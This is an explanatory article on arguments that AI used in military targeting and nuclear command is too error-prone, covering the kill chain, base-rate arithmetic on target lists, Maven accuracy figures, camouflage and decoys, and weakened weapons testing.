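# Unreliability arguments against AI in military targeting and nuclear command

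## What do militaries use AI for, and what does "unreliable" mean here?

Unreliability arguments against military AI are objections to using artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose whom to attack or prepare nuclear decisions, because the software makes mistakes that its users do not catch. Human rights groups, safety engineers and some retired officers make these arguments. The arguments differ from the moral objection that no machine should take a life, and from the fear that AI systems might escape their operators' control. Someone can consider a tool too error-prone for targeting and still welcome a more reliable one.

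The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, lists autonomous weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis as uses. A criticism of one use may not apply to another, because a bad forecast of demand for spare parts wastes money, while a bad match between a face and a list of fighters can kill the wrong person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) therefore discusses each kind of system separately, and within decision support it distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in Klonick, Feldstein and Patja's podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (2026) that an army cannot download AI targeting as a single model, because targeting also requires surveillance equipment,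 data pipelines and battle-management software.

Commanders want AI mainly for speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the Middle East, has said that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or even days, and that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 broadcast, played the remark to Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She agreed about the speed but disputed the value of that final human decision.

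### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the series of steps from first noticing a target to checking the result of a strike. *What is the kill chain*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a sequence from detection to assessment of the outcome. US officers learn the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The version used here, from *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, has six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. Airwars, a non-profit that studies civilian harm in war, published this interactive account with the AI Now Institute in July 2026.

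Airwars illustrates the stages with an invented war between two neighbouring countries. Real targeting platforms are secret, and outsiders cannot work out in detail how a given army uses them. Airwars says the technology in the story is real and that advanced militaries use it today, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

Militaries use AI to search surveillance data for possible threats. For example, an army watching a town across the border from which enemy forces have launched attacks might use software to scan satellite images for changes. Such software relies mainly on two techniques. A convolutional neural network learns to recognise visual patterns from large numbers of example images. An autoencoder learns to compress an image and rebuild it. After training on ordinary scenes, it rebuilds them well, so a poor reconstruction points to something unusual. In a month the software might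 flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The flag shows only that the activity is unusual. A charity delivering food to an empty building would look odd too, and Airwars notes that such systems can have difficulty telling threats from ordinary variation.

The army then monitors the centre by drawing a virtual boundary, called a geofence, around it and logging every phone that crosses, dozens of visits a day. One day a SIM card sets off an alert, and shortly afterwards the phone sends a text message. The system intercepts the message and passes it for translation to a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, which learns from huge quantities of text to predict what words come next. The translation contains the phrase "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift can see the original message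 but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away.

At the identification stage the army tries to establish who the phone's owner is and whether he is a fighter. Telecoms records match the SIM card to a man of 30 called Christo. A scoring system has already given every resident a number from one to ten for the likelihood of belonging to the enemy force, and it classes anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo has a seven. Such scores typically come from decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions about their data (does this person call known fighters, and how often?), or from random forests, which pool the answers of many trees. The evidence against Christo includes these items:

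- two Facebook posts that the software read as possibly endorsing the enemy
- enemy fighters among about 30% of his Facebook connections and 20% of his Instagram followers
- six phone calls to members of the enemy force in two weeks
- three recent trips near one of its bases, picked up by hacked street cameras

Each of these would also fit a shopkeeper or a cousin. The analyst has three minutes to go through them, skips some, and confirms the score. The software then produces an intelligence report for the unit's command.

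Selection is the step from a suspect to a decision to strike. In the story, a drone films the community centre while image-recognition software labels objects in the footage as large boxes and, based on size and gait, four people as "military-aged males". The analyst recommends a strike before the trucks can leave. Other selection software does not analyse images. Drone Wars's *Drone footage shows 'manifestly unlawful' US strike on civilians* describes a British exercise in Estonia in which a program called PRIISM handled legal review, estimated collateral damage and matched weapons to targets. The best-known systems of recent wars are also used around this stage: the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted platform for combining data and picking targets, and Lavender and the Gospel, which reportedly proposed people and buildings for Israel to attack in Gaza.

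During the strike itself, some drones now use software to steer when they lose their pilot's signal. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian drones with AI navigation can often do with one or two aircraft what used to take eight or nine. Antipov (2026), summarising the Airwars account in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("The human in the loop exists only on paper"), writes that satellite-signal jamming and radio interference degrade the recurrent neural networks that may guide such attacks. These networks process a stream of readings in order and carry forward a memory of the earlier ones. After the strike, software helps to assess what was hit. An error at this stage can leave a dead civilian recorded as a fighter, and nobody then checks why he was on the target list.

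According to Antipov, Airwars cites a recent book on US military AI which found that in some operations humans took a direct part in only two of the cycle's six stages and partly supervised one other. Nobody outside the military can say how typical those operations are. The Christo story needs similar caution, because Airwars chose the three minutes, the threshold of seven and the absent translator to make a point. The story is good evidence of where an error can enter and be passed on, but not of how often that happens.

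### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Nearly everything in Christo's story is a decision support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon, by contrast, as a system that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari 2026). Such weapons predate the current debate. The Phalanx, a ship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980 and can find, track and fire at a target, then check whether it was destroyed, without operator input.

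*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines the usual terms for a person's role in an automated process. A human *in* the loop is directly involved in the process, a human *on* the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a human *off* the loop is absent from it. Decision support puts a human in the loop by definition, and officials often respond to worries about error by saying that this person will correct the machine's mistakes.

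Khlaaf calls the separation "pretty superficial in practice". If the person approves whatever appears on the screen, the software has in effect chosen the target. That is an empirical claim about how people behave, and it may hold in some headquarters but not others. The legal difference remains either way. The ICRC wrote in a 2025 paper that the humans using a system must comply with the law, since the system cannot, and that decision support may help to reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use it properly. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, compared the two families and found that both affect the human role in targeting decisions, but that a key difference is the scope of their use. Decision support can enter at any stage of the cycle, including long before anyone considers firing a weapon.

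### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons have their own chain of systems, described by two abbreviations that even specialists confuse. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes them. Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, and later directed its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear operations, which in the United States belongs to the president. It covers managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and passing on orders. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of doing this: the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which leaders get warning and give orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.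 A leader may have days or weeks to deliberate, or only a few minutes if the plan is to launch on warning of an incoming attack.

The distinction matters because public promises mostly concern authority. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Their agreement does not cover what software may do to the information people use to make that judgment. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought AI was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems, such as conventional sensors and intelligence analysis.

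### Brittleness, hallucination and automation bias

Three technical terms recur in the critics' case. The first two name faults in software and the third a habit of its users.

*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of accuracy when conditions differ from those a system's makers trained or tested it on. A phone that has unlocked by face recognition every day for a year may fail to unlock the first time its owner wears ski goggles and a scarf, whereas a person would only find the face harder to recognise. The owner could not have predicted this failure from the year of success. Khlaaf thinks brittleness is especially damaging in war, where unfamiliar situations are common.

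A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources. For example, a chatbot asked for a novelist's lesser-known books may include one that does not exist, giving it a plausible title and year of publication and describing it as confidently as the real ones. In the Airwars story, hallucinations could appear in translations and in summaries of social media posts, which the analyst has no time to compare with the originals.

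*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A hurried writer using a spell-checker may accept a wrong correction because the program offered it, or overlook "form" where "from" should be because the program did not underline it. Time pressure makes automation bias worse, which is why the three minutes matter in Christo's case. Shanahan says he is equally wary of the opposite fault, because people who reject a machine's correct output in favour of gut instinct could do as much damage in a nuclear crisis.

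### Three meanings of "unreliable"

Critics use "unreliable" for at least three complaints, often within one paragraph, and each requires different evidence. The translation tool in Christo's story, with invented numbers, can illustrate all three.

If the tool mistranslates one message in five, it is *often wrong*, and anyone can show this by checking a sample against human translators. Khlaaf makes this complaint when she puts the baseline accuracy and reliability of AI in targeting at 30 to 60% and says this is not really different from indiscriminate attack. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because she did not name a system or a test in the interview and a single range can hardly cover translation, image recognition and risk scoring. Better software would also address this complaint more directly than the others.

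Now suppose the tool mistranslates only one message in a hundred overall, but one in three when the sender uses a rural dialect that its training data lacked. Despite its low average error rate, the tool is *unpredictably wrong*, because its users do not know when to distrust it. A steady, known error is much easier to handle. If a bathroom scale always shows two kilos too many, its owner can subtract two. Unpredictable errors come mainly from brittleness, but they can also arise when several models use one another's outputs and produce results that no test of a single model would reveal. Shanahan worries about such emergent behaviour in nuclear systems, where he says the standard for accuracy and reliability is absolute.

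Finally, the tool can be *wrong in ways the user cannot see*. Its rare mistakes might read as smoothly as its correct translations, so an analyst who cannot read the original would not notice them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) stresses this sense, warning that AI can produce false or misleading information and reproduce discrimination, often in ways that are hard to detect. Detection is even harder with a chain of systems, because the person reviews material that other programs have already collected, filtered, translated and classified, without the raw evidence.

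Such errors can go undetected even after a strike. In February 2024 a US air strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to a commentary from Newcastle University (2026), a senior US official acknowledged at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The US military later told Airwars and *The Independent* that nothing indicated any use of AI in the targeting process, and then that it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not so far covered the technology used to choose targets. The case does not establish that software made the mistake, but a military that does not record whether it used AI in a strike cannot count the errors AI causes, so any accuracy figure it gives for live operations will be incomplete.

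A system can also improve on one of the three complaints while getting worse on another. Shanahan called language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, while granting that they were improving rapidly. Brittleness and opacity are the second and third complaints, and a model's average score can rise without fixing either. A higher score may even make hidden errors more dangerous, because an analyst who has seen a tool be right five hundred times has less reason to check its next answer.

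## How does the argument get from an imperfect tool to wrongful deaths?

Every source of intelligence makes mistakes, so the bare fact that software errs proves little. The critics' argument needs several more steps, and they rarely set them all out in one place. Put together from their writings, it has four premises:

1. The tool makes mistakes in the field, at a rate nobody knows.
2. The people using it trust it too much and catch few of those mistakes.
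3. Speed and volume multiply the mistakes that get through.
4. Nobody can undo a death, and armies seldom trace one back to the tool in order to correct it.

The conclusion is that armies using such tools will cause wrongful deaths, meaning they will kill people they would have spared had they known the facts. This definition excludes civilians whose deaths a commander knowingly accepts when ordering a strike.

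### A target list in numbers

A tool that seems good can still wrongly flag many civilians, as an invented example shows. A territory has 500,000 adults, of whom 15,000 are fighters. An army runs a classifier, a program that sorts people into groups, over all of them. It finds 90% of the fighters, which puts 13,500 of them on a list. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 485,000 adults, which adds 24,250 civilians, so 64% of the people on the list are civilians.

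The program has not malfunctioned. Civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to one, so a small share of the civilians is more people than nearly all of the fighters. The proportion of fighters in the population, here 3%, is called the base rate, and people often forget it when reasoning about rare things. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* applies the same reasoning to mass screening for terrorist plots. It cites a rough calculation by the security expert Bruce Schneier in which each real threat comes with tens of millions of false alarms.

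A commander needs to know how much of the list is wrong, and nobody can work that out from the accuracy figure alone. The classifier gave the right answer for 474,250 of the 500,000 adults, so its makers could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate. An "error rate" is just as ambiguous unless it is clear what it is a share of. Defense One (2024) repeats a reported rate of nearly 10% for Israel's Lavender, which would be far worse if it meant the share of all civilians wrongly flagged than if it meant the share of the list that was wrong.

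Now add a reviewer who removes one wrong name in five and never strikes off a real fighter.

| False-positive rate | Review | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 13,500 | 24,250 | 64% |
| 5% | removes one error in five | 13,500 | 19,400 | 59% |
| 0.5% | none | 13,500 | 2,425 | 15% |
| 0.5% | removes one error in five | 13,500 | 1,940 | 13% |

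The reviewer makes little difference. He would have to catch nine errors in ten to do as much good as the tenfold better classifier.

The list does not predict how many people will die, because an army may never strike most of the people on it, and a strike can kill bystanders who were on no list. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) distinguishes between deciding which groups are lawful targets, classifying individuals, and finding the chosen person. A mistake at any of these steps can kill a civilian. If the software that locates people by their phones picked out the wrong person one time in ten, the army would go after 1,350 other people even if the list contained only the 13,500 fighters.

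### Volume and the missing feedback

Suppose analysts working by hand could compile only 600 names, a third of them wrong, endangering 200 civilians. The better classifier in the table produces a list that is only 15% wrong but endangers 2,425 civilians. Each name on its list is more likely to be correct, but the list puts twelve times as many civilians at risk because it is so much longer. A defender of the software could answer that it also finds 13,500 fighters where the analysts found 400, so it endangers fewer civilians per fighter. Both calculations are correct. Which one matters depends on whether, without the software, the army would have attacked fewer people or attacked just as many with less knowledge of who they were.

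AI can let militaries process more targets with fewer people, which leaves less time to check each one. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check was eroding. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US vice admiral said a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people had to check 5,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift, each target would get just under three minutes. This calculation is only an illustration, because no one has reported that combination of figures.

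Many civilian tools are improved because the people affected report errors. When a bank's software blocks a genuine payment, the customer rings up, and the bank learns that the alert was false. People killed in a military strike cannot report the error, so somebody else has to investigate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

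If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then misjudged what it was. Investigators who looked only for a software fault would find none, even though the software's detection led to the attack. The number of strikes Maven has assisted remains classified, as Shabibi notes, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate even for the cases they know about.

### Who relies on which premise

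Heidy Khlaaf defends all four premises but relies mostly on low accuracy. "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions," she told Gizmodo, in a remark the AI Now Institute republished. In the August 2026 interview about her joint report with Airwars, she stressed that militaries chain flawed algorithms together, so one program's mistakes feed into the next. If four programs in a row are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all four are right only 66% of the time. Khlaaf also doubts human review, which she calls "not always a meaningful mitigation" in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, because nobody can go through the thousands of data points behind a model's answer. After a bad strike, she adds, it is hard to tell whether faulty data, a human instruction or a hallucination was to blame, and this lets commanders "launder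 accountability" through the machine.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, bases his argument on unreliability and irreversible harm. In *Code Red for Humanity?*, Marcus (2026) wrote that generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) is not "remotely reliable enough" for life-or-death decisions, and that "one hallucination could ruin your whole planet". This nuclear version of the argument does not depend on the premise about volume, since a single uncaught mistake would be enough to cause such harm.

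Marcus was more guarded the day after a strike killed children at a school in Minab, Iran. In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, he said he had no idea whether AI had played a part, and that without empirical studies of collateral damage nobody would know whether it was helping or hurting. Someone who doesn't know that can still oppose using the technology, but only by placing the burden of proof on the military, as Marcus does. He also insists that people decide what error rate and how many civilian deaths to tolerate, and compares blaming an algorithm to blaming dice that someone rolled to pick targets. Likewise, it is the commander in the invented territory who chooses to accept a list that is 64% wrong.

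Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, objects to generative AI in weapons because no one can predict when it will fail. Her position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, cites high hallucination rates, but many of its figures come from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Her point about prediction holds up better, because an operator can't tell from a falling average error rate which answer to doubt. She adds that operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded, and that overloaded people tend to accept what the machine recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. She argues that weapons often leave no time for a person to step in, as remote staff do when a self-driving car's software is stuck.

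Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is concerned almost entirely with the users. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate their ability. In one of her wargames, players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command systems. Many disregarded the rules' warning that its effects were uncertain, and those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use it. The game tested faith in a cyber weapon, so it is indirect evidence about AI, but she also cites experiments in which inexperienced teachers and investors were overconfident with AI. She fears a "binary trust" in which soldiers believe all of a system's output or, after it fails them, none of it.

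### If a premise fails

If testers established the tool's error rate in the field and it held steady, the tool would still flag innocent people. But a commander could estimate how many beforehand, and could set a stricter threshold or refuse to use the list. The dispute would then be about how many errors are acceptable. Stricter thresholds also miss more real targets, as Wolf points out.

If users did not overtrust the tool, it would become a search aid. A reviewer who caught 19 errors in 20 would cut the 24,250 civilians on the first list to about 1,200, or 8% of the names left. At half an hour a name, 20 reviewers would need about 24 weeks to get through the 37,750 names, against a little over two weeks at three minutes each. The check cannot be both careful and very fast, and commanders mainly want AI for its speed. Some witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval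 at such speeds may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Low volume changes the arithmetic most. If the army runs the 5% classifier only on 1,000 people whom it already suspects for other reasons, half of them fighters, it flags 450 fighters and 25 civilians, so about 5% of the list is wrong. This estimate is somewhat low, since innocent people who have already attracted suspicion probably resemble fighters more than the average civilian does. Even so, the objection that remains applies to any fallible informant.

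The last premise has two parts, and either can fail without the other. If soldiers used the list to decide whom to stop and question, a wrongly listed man would lose an afternoon or perhaps some months in detention, which is serious, but he could still protest. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* similarly argues that oversight can work as a backstop where errors are visible and people can revisit decisions, but works less well in a crisis. If errors still killed people but investigators reliably traced them, the tool could improve, though too late for its first victims. Tracing errors is easier for some tools than for others. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that soldiers can in principle verify whether a classifier really saw an enemy vehicle, and retrain it if it did not, while generative AI used for analysis and planning poses a harder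 problem.

### Ban, confine or test first

People who accept the premises still disagree about what to do. The broadest demand came in June 2026, when more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in kill chains, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). Their text, Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, asks companies and states to stop supplying such systems. The halt would cover both a well-tested program for spotting tanks and a chatbot that summarises intercepted messages. Unreliability alone hardly justifies treating the two alike, but the signatories also appeal to accountability and the laws of war.

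Cummings wants a narrower ban on generative AI in the control or targeting of any weapon, even as an assistant to a human. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have proper places to test. She does not object to using generative AI for office work or brainstorming. Marcus likewise thinks AI might help with logistics and planning while making more errors in targeting.

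One compromise is to confine AI to minor tasks, but it is hard to define which tasks are minor. Cummings counts language translation among the benign uses, though she also cites evidence of hallucinations in it. In Christo's story, a translated text message triggers the emergency that ends with a recommendation to strike. The same tool is harmless when it translates a supplier's invoice, so a rule would have to account for how people use the output as well as the type of software.

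Schneider thinks AI could make war more discriminate and reduce the influence of fear, anger and fatigue. She does not ask for a ban, but she wants armies to train users to question AI's answers and developers to put safety first. If the main fault lies in the software, as Khlaaf holds, such training can do only so much, because an analyst who has three minutes and doesn't know the dialect has little basis for questioning an answer.

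Cummings acknowledges that testing military AI before deployment is difficult. By her count, military drones went through 30 years of development before they were first deployed, while generative AI had no period of military development at all. Yet she accepts that such systems probably cannot mature in simulation alone, since developers discovered that self-driving cars brake for objects that aren't there only once the cars were on real roads. State agencies decided that the risk to the public was worth taking, but she rejects taking that risk with weapons. She proposes physical test ranges, funded publicly and privately, where developers could expose systems to rare and awkward situations under controlled conditions. The ranges would be very expensive, and they would also have to imitate an enemy who is trying to deceive the software.

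## Why does targeting software fail outside its test conditions?

Test ranges like those Cummings proposes would expose a weakness in how image-recognition software learns. A detector, a program that draws a labelled box around a tank in a drone picture, is trained on many pictures in which people have already marked the tanks. Its makers adjust its internal numbers until its boxes match the human markings. The detector contains no definition of a tank, so anything that usually accompanies a tank in those pictures can help it place the boxes correctly. If most of the tanks stood on pale sand, it may need only a dark shape on a pale background. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. The shortcut also works in testing if the makers test on pictures set aside from the same collection.

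Targeting software fails when the images it receives differ from those it was trained on, which engineers call a distribution shift or domain shift. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on clean, sunny images that performs poorly in the rain. A familiar object may look different, like a tank under snow, or the training images may not have included that kind of object, like a combine harvester, in which case every label the detector can give is wrong. Aerial images also vary in viewpoint, scale and light, and aerial detectors remain vulnerable to all three, according to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026).

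### Camouflage and decoys

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage, then tested it on vehicles with and without camouflage. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately it identifies and locates vehicles, fell from 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and other foliage lowered the score most (to 54.1), followed by netting (60.4). Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline, lowered it least (75.4).

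These photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicle in clear view, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. A drone looking for a hidden vehicle from high up has a harder task. But an army could train on far more than 24 pictures of each type, so military systems may not show a drop of the same size.

Detectors can miss camouflaged objects and mistake decoys for real ones. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* recounts the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2020. An algorithm searched commercial satellite images and identified an inflatable tank standing in the open. This counted as a success in the exercise, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and the same detection would be a mistake.

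A bigger model does not reliably solve the problem. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors that look for landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. The detectors' ranking changed in unfamiliar conditions, and larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones. An army that buys the winner of a single trial may therefore get the wrong program for the conditions it later fights in.

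### Labels, sensors and confidence scores

Targeting software can also fail because its training data was mislabeled. If the analysts who labeled the training footage mistook some decoys for missile launchers, the detector learns to flag decoys. A test that uses the same analysts' labels then counts those errors as correct.

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several instruments, is supposed to make up for the weaknesses of each. Maven uses radar and infrared to see through cloud, and can add phone locations and social media posts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Fusion software has to align the readings in place and time, decide which belong to the same object, and merge them into one estimate. Suppose a camera, a radar and a heat sensor each mistake a lorry for a launcher one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only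 one time in a thousand. But a metal decoy with a heater inside can fool all three at once. The software can also match a reading to the wrong object, for instance by attaching a fighter's phone signal to the car next to his. And fusion cannot correct outdated intelligence, such as that reportedly behind the strike on the Minab school.

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each detection. The score is well calibrated if the detector is right nine times in ten when it reports 90%. The score depends on how well the image matches patterns from training, so it can stay high when conditions are new and the match is accidental. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data.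 Raising the minimum score for accepting a detection would be a poor way to remove such errors, because the wrong answers also have high scores.

### The Maven figures from 2024

The most quoted accuracy figures for American targeting software come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data overrepresented deserts, and it was less accurate elsewhere.

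Later accounts differ on what the test measured. DailyAI's *Modern battlefields have become a breeding ground for experimental AI weaponry* reports that the task was to identify a tank in various kinds of imagery and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow, citing the Kyiv Independent's account of Bloomberg's data. Air Force Times refers to objects in general and puts the rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. If the task was only to recognise tanks, the figures don't measure how well Maven recognises people.

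As retold, the figures also seem to count how many real objects the software recognised but not how often it flagged something harmless. Two reports from Maven's early days show how much these measures can differ. A week after its first combat trials began, Maven was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Yet Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The reports may describe different versions or places, but both could be true of one program. If it detected 80 of 100 vehicles but also flagged 100 rocks and shadows as vehicles, 56% of its detections would be wrong.

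No later public figure seems to measure the same thing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a dramatic improvement since 2024 but gives no accuracy rate, and the assessment it starts from compared the size of targeting teams. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to Maven today. The 2024 comparison with analysts was also incomplete, because people never look at most of the imagery. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. Software that finds 60% of the tanks in images nobody would have looked at is still useful for searching, if someone then checks what it finds.

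### What Ukrainian drone makers report

Ukraine has more experience than almost any other country in using such software against a hidden enemy. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate with no published test behind it, but he builds semi-autonomous drones and has little commercial reason to understate their performance. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter said a human operator makes the final decision to strike. Matviyuk still wants to reduce the operator's role, and thinks autonomous targeting works well in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open.

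Other reports from Ukraine are much more favourable, but they mostly concern an easier task. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision that lets a drone store an image of a target and stay locked on as the target moves. If an operator has already picked the target, the software only has to follow it for the last few hundred metres. Trench Art reports that small quadcopters began using such guidance on a large scale in 2025 and fixed-wing drones in 2026. The guidance can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, according to data cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, but that is little evidence of how well the software finds a hidden vehicle by itself.

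The United States has struggled with this harder task. The podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an attempt to move Maven's algorithms, built to find things like tanks in satellite images, onto drones that would hunt Chinese ships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says automatic target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". She has also heard the argument that errors matter less at sea, because civilian ships would have had time to leave the area and a high proportion of the ships there would be enemy vessels.

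### Why testing is hard

Carroll Quade, who heads the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". He wants more simulation, which testers would have to keep checking against physical trials.

Testers also lack enough examples for which they know the right answer. The TNO team's test set held only 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles, covering seven of its 15 types. To be 95% confident that a program errs less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. Even that result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and an enemy who learns what the software misses has a strong reason to change the conditions.

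A test result also holds only for the version tested. A rifle stays the same after it passes its trials, but developers keep updating targeting software after its approval, and each round of retraining can change its errors.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, whose initials stand for Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, gives the Pentagon an independent check on new weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The number had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, though some left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled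 them.

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one of the two directorates that disappeared handled emerging technologies. Its acting head had co-sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a study of how to test AI and other systems that change over time. Remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they now had more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but GAO did not identify a case of this.

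Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He also defended faster buying in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That trade can be reasonable, since a soldier who waits years for a well-tested tool is in danger in the meantime. The argument is less convincing for targeting software, because civilians bear much of the risk when the software fails.

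The office's March 2026 report has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. Other parts of the Pentagon may well have tested Maven, but outsiders have no result from the independent office. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still online in mid-August and published copies. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure, but in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two members of Congress cited a law requiring an unclassified version of the report. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that a separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

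### Retraining on battlefield data

Developers reply that they can retrain a model that does badly in a new place. The best example is Maven in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Manson says, the software was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The American team gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had the algorithms retrained overnight. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, 267 of them on its busiest day. These counts show that the software had become useful, but not how often it was right. Ukrainian firms have since made retraining routine. They prefer small models trained on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and CSIS notes that developers can quickly update them as the battlefield changes.

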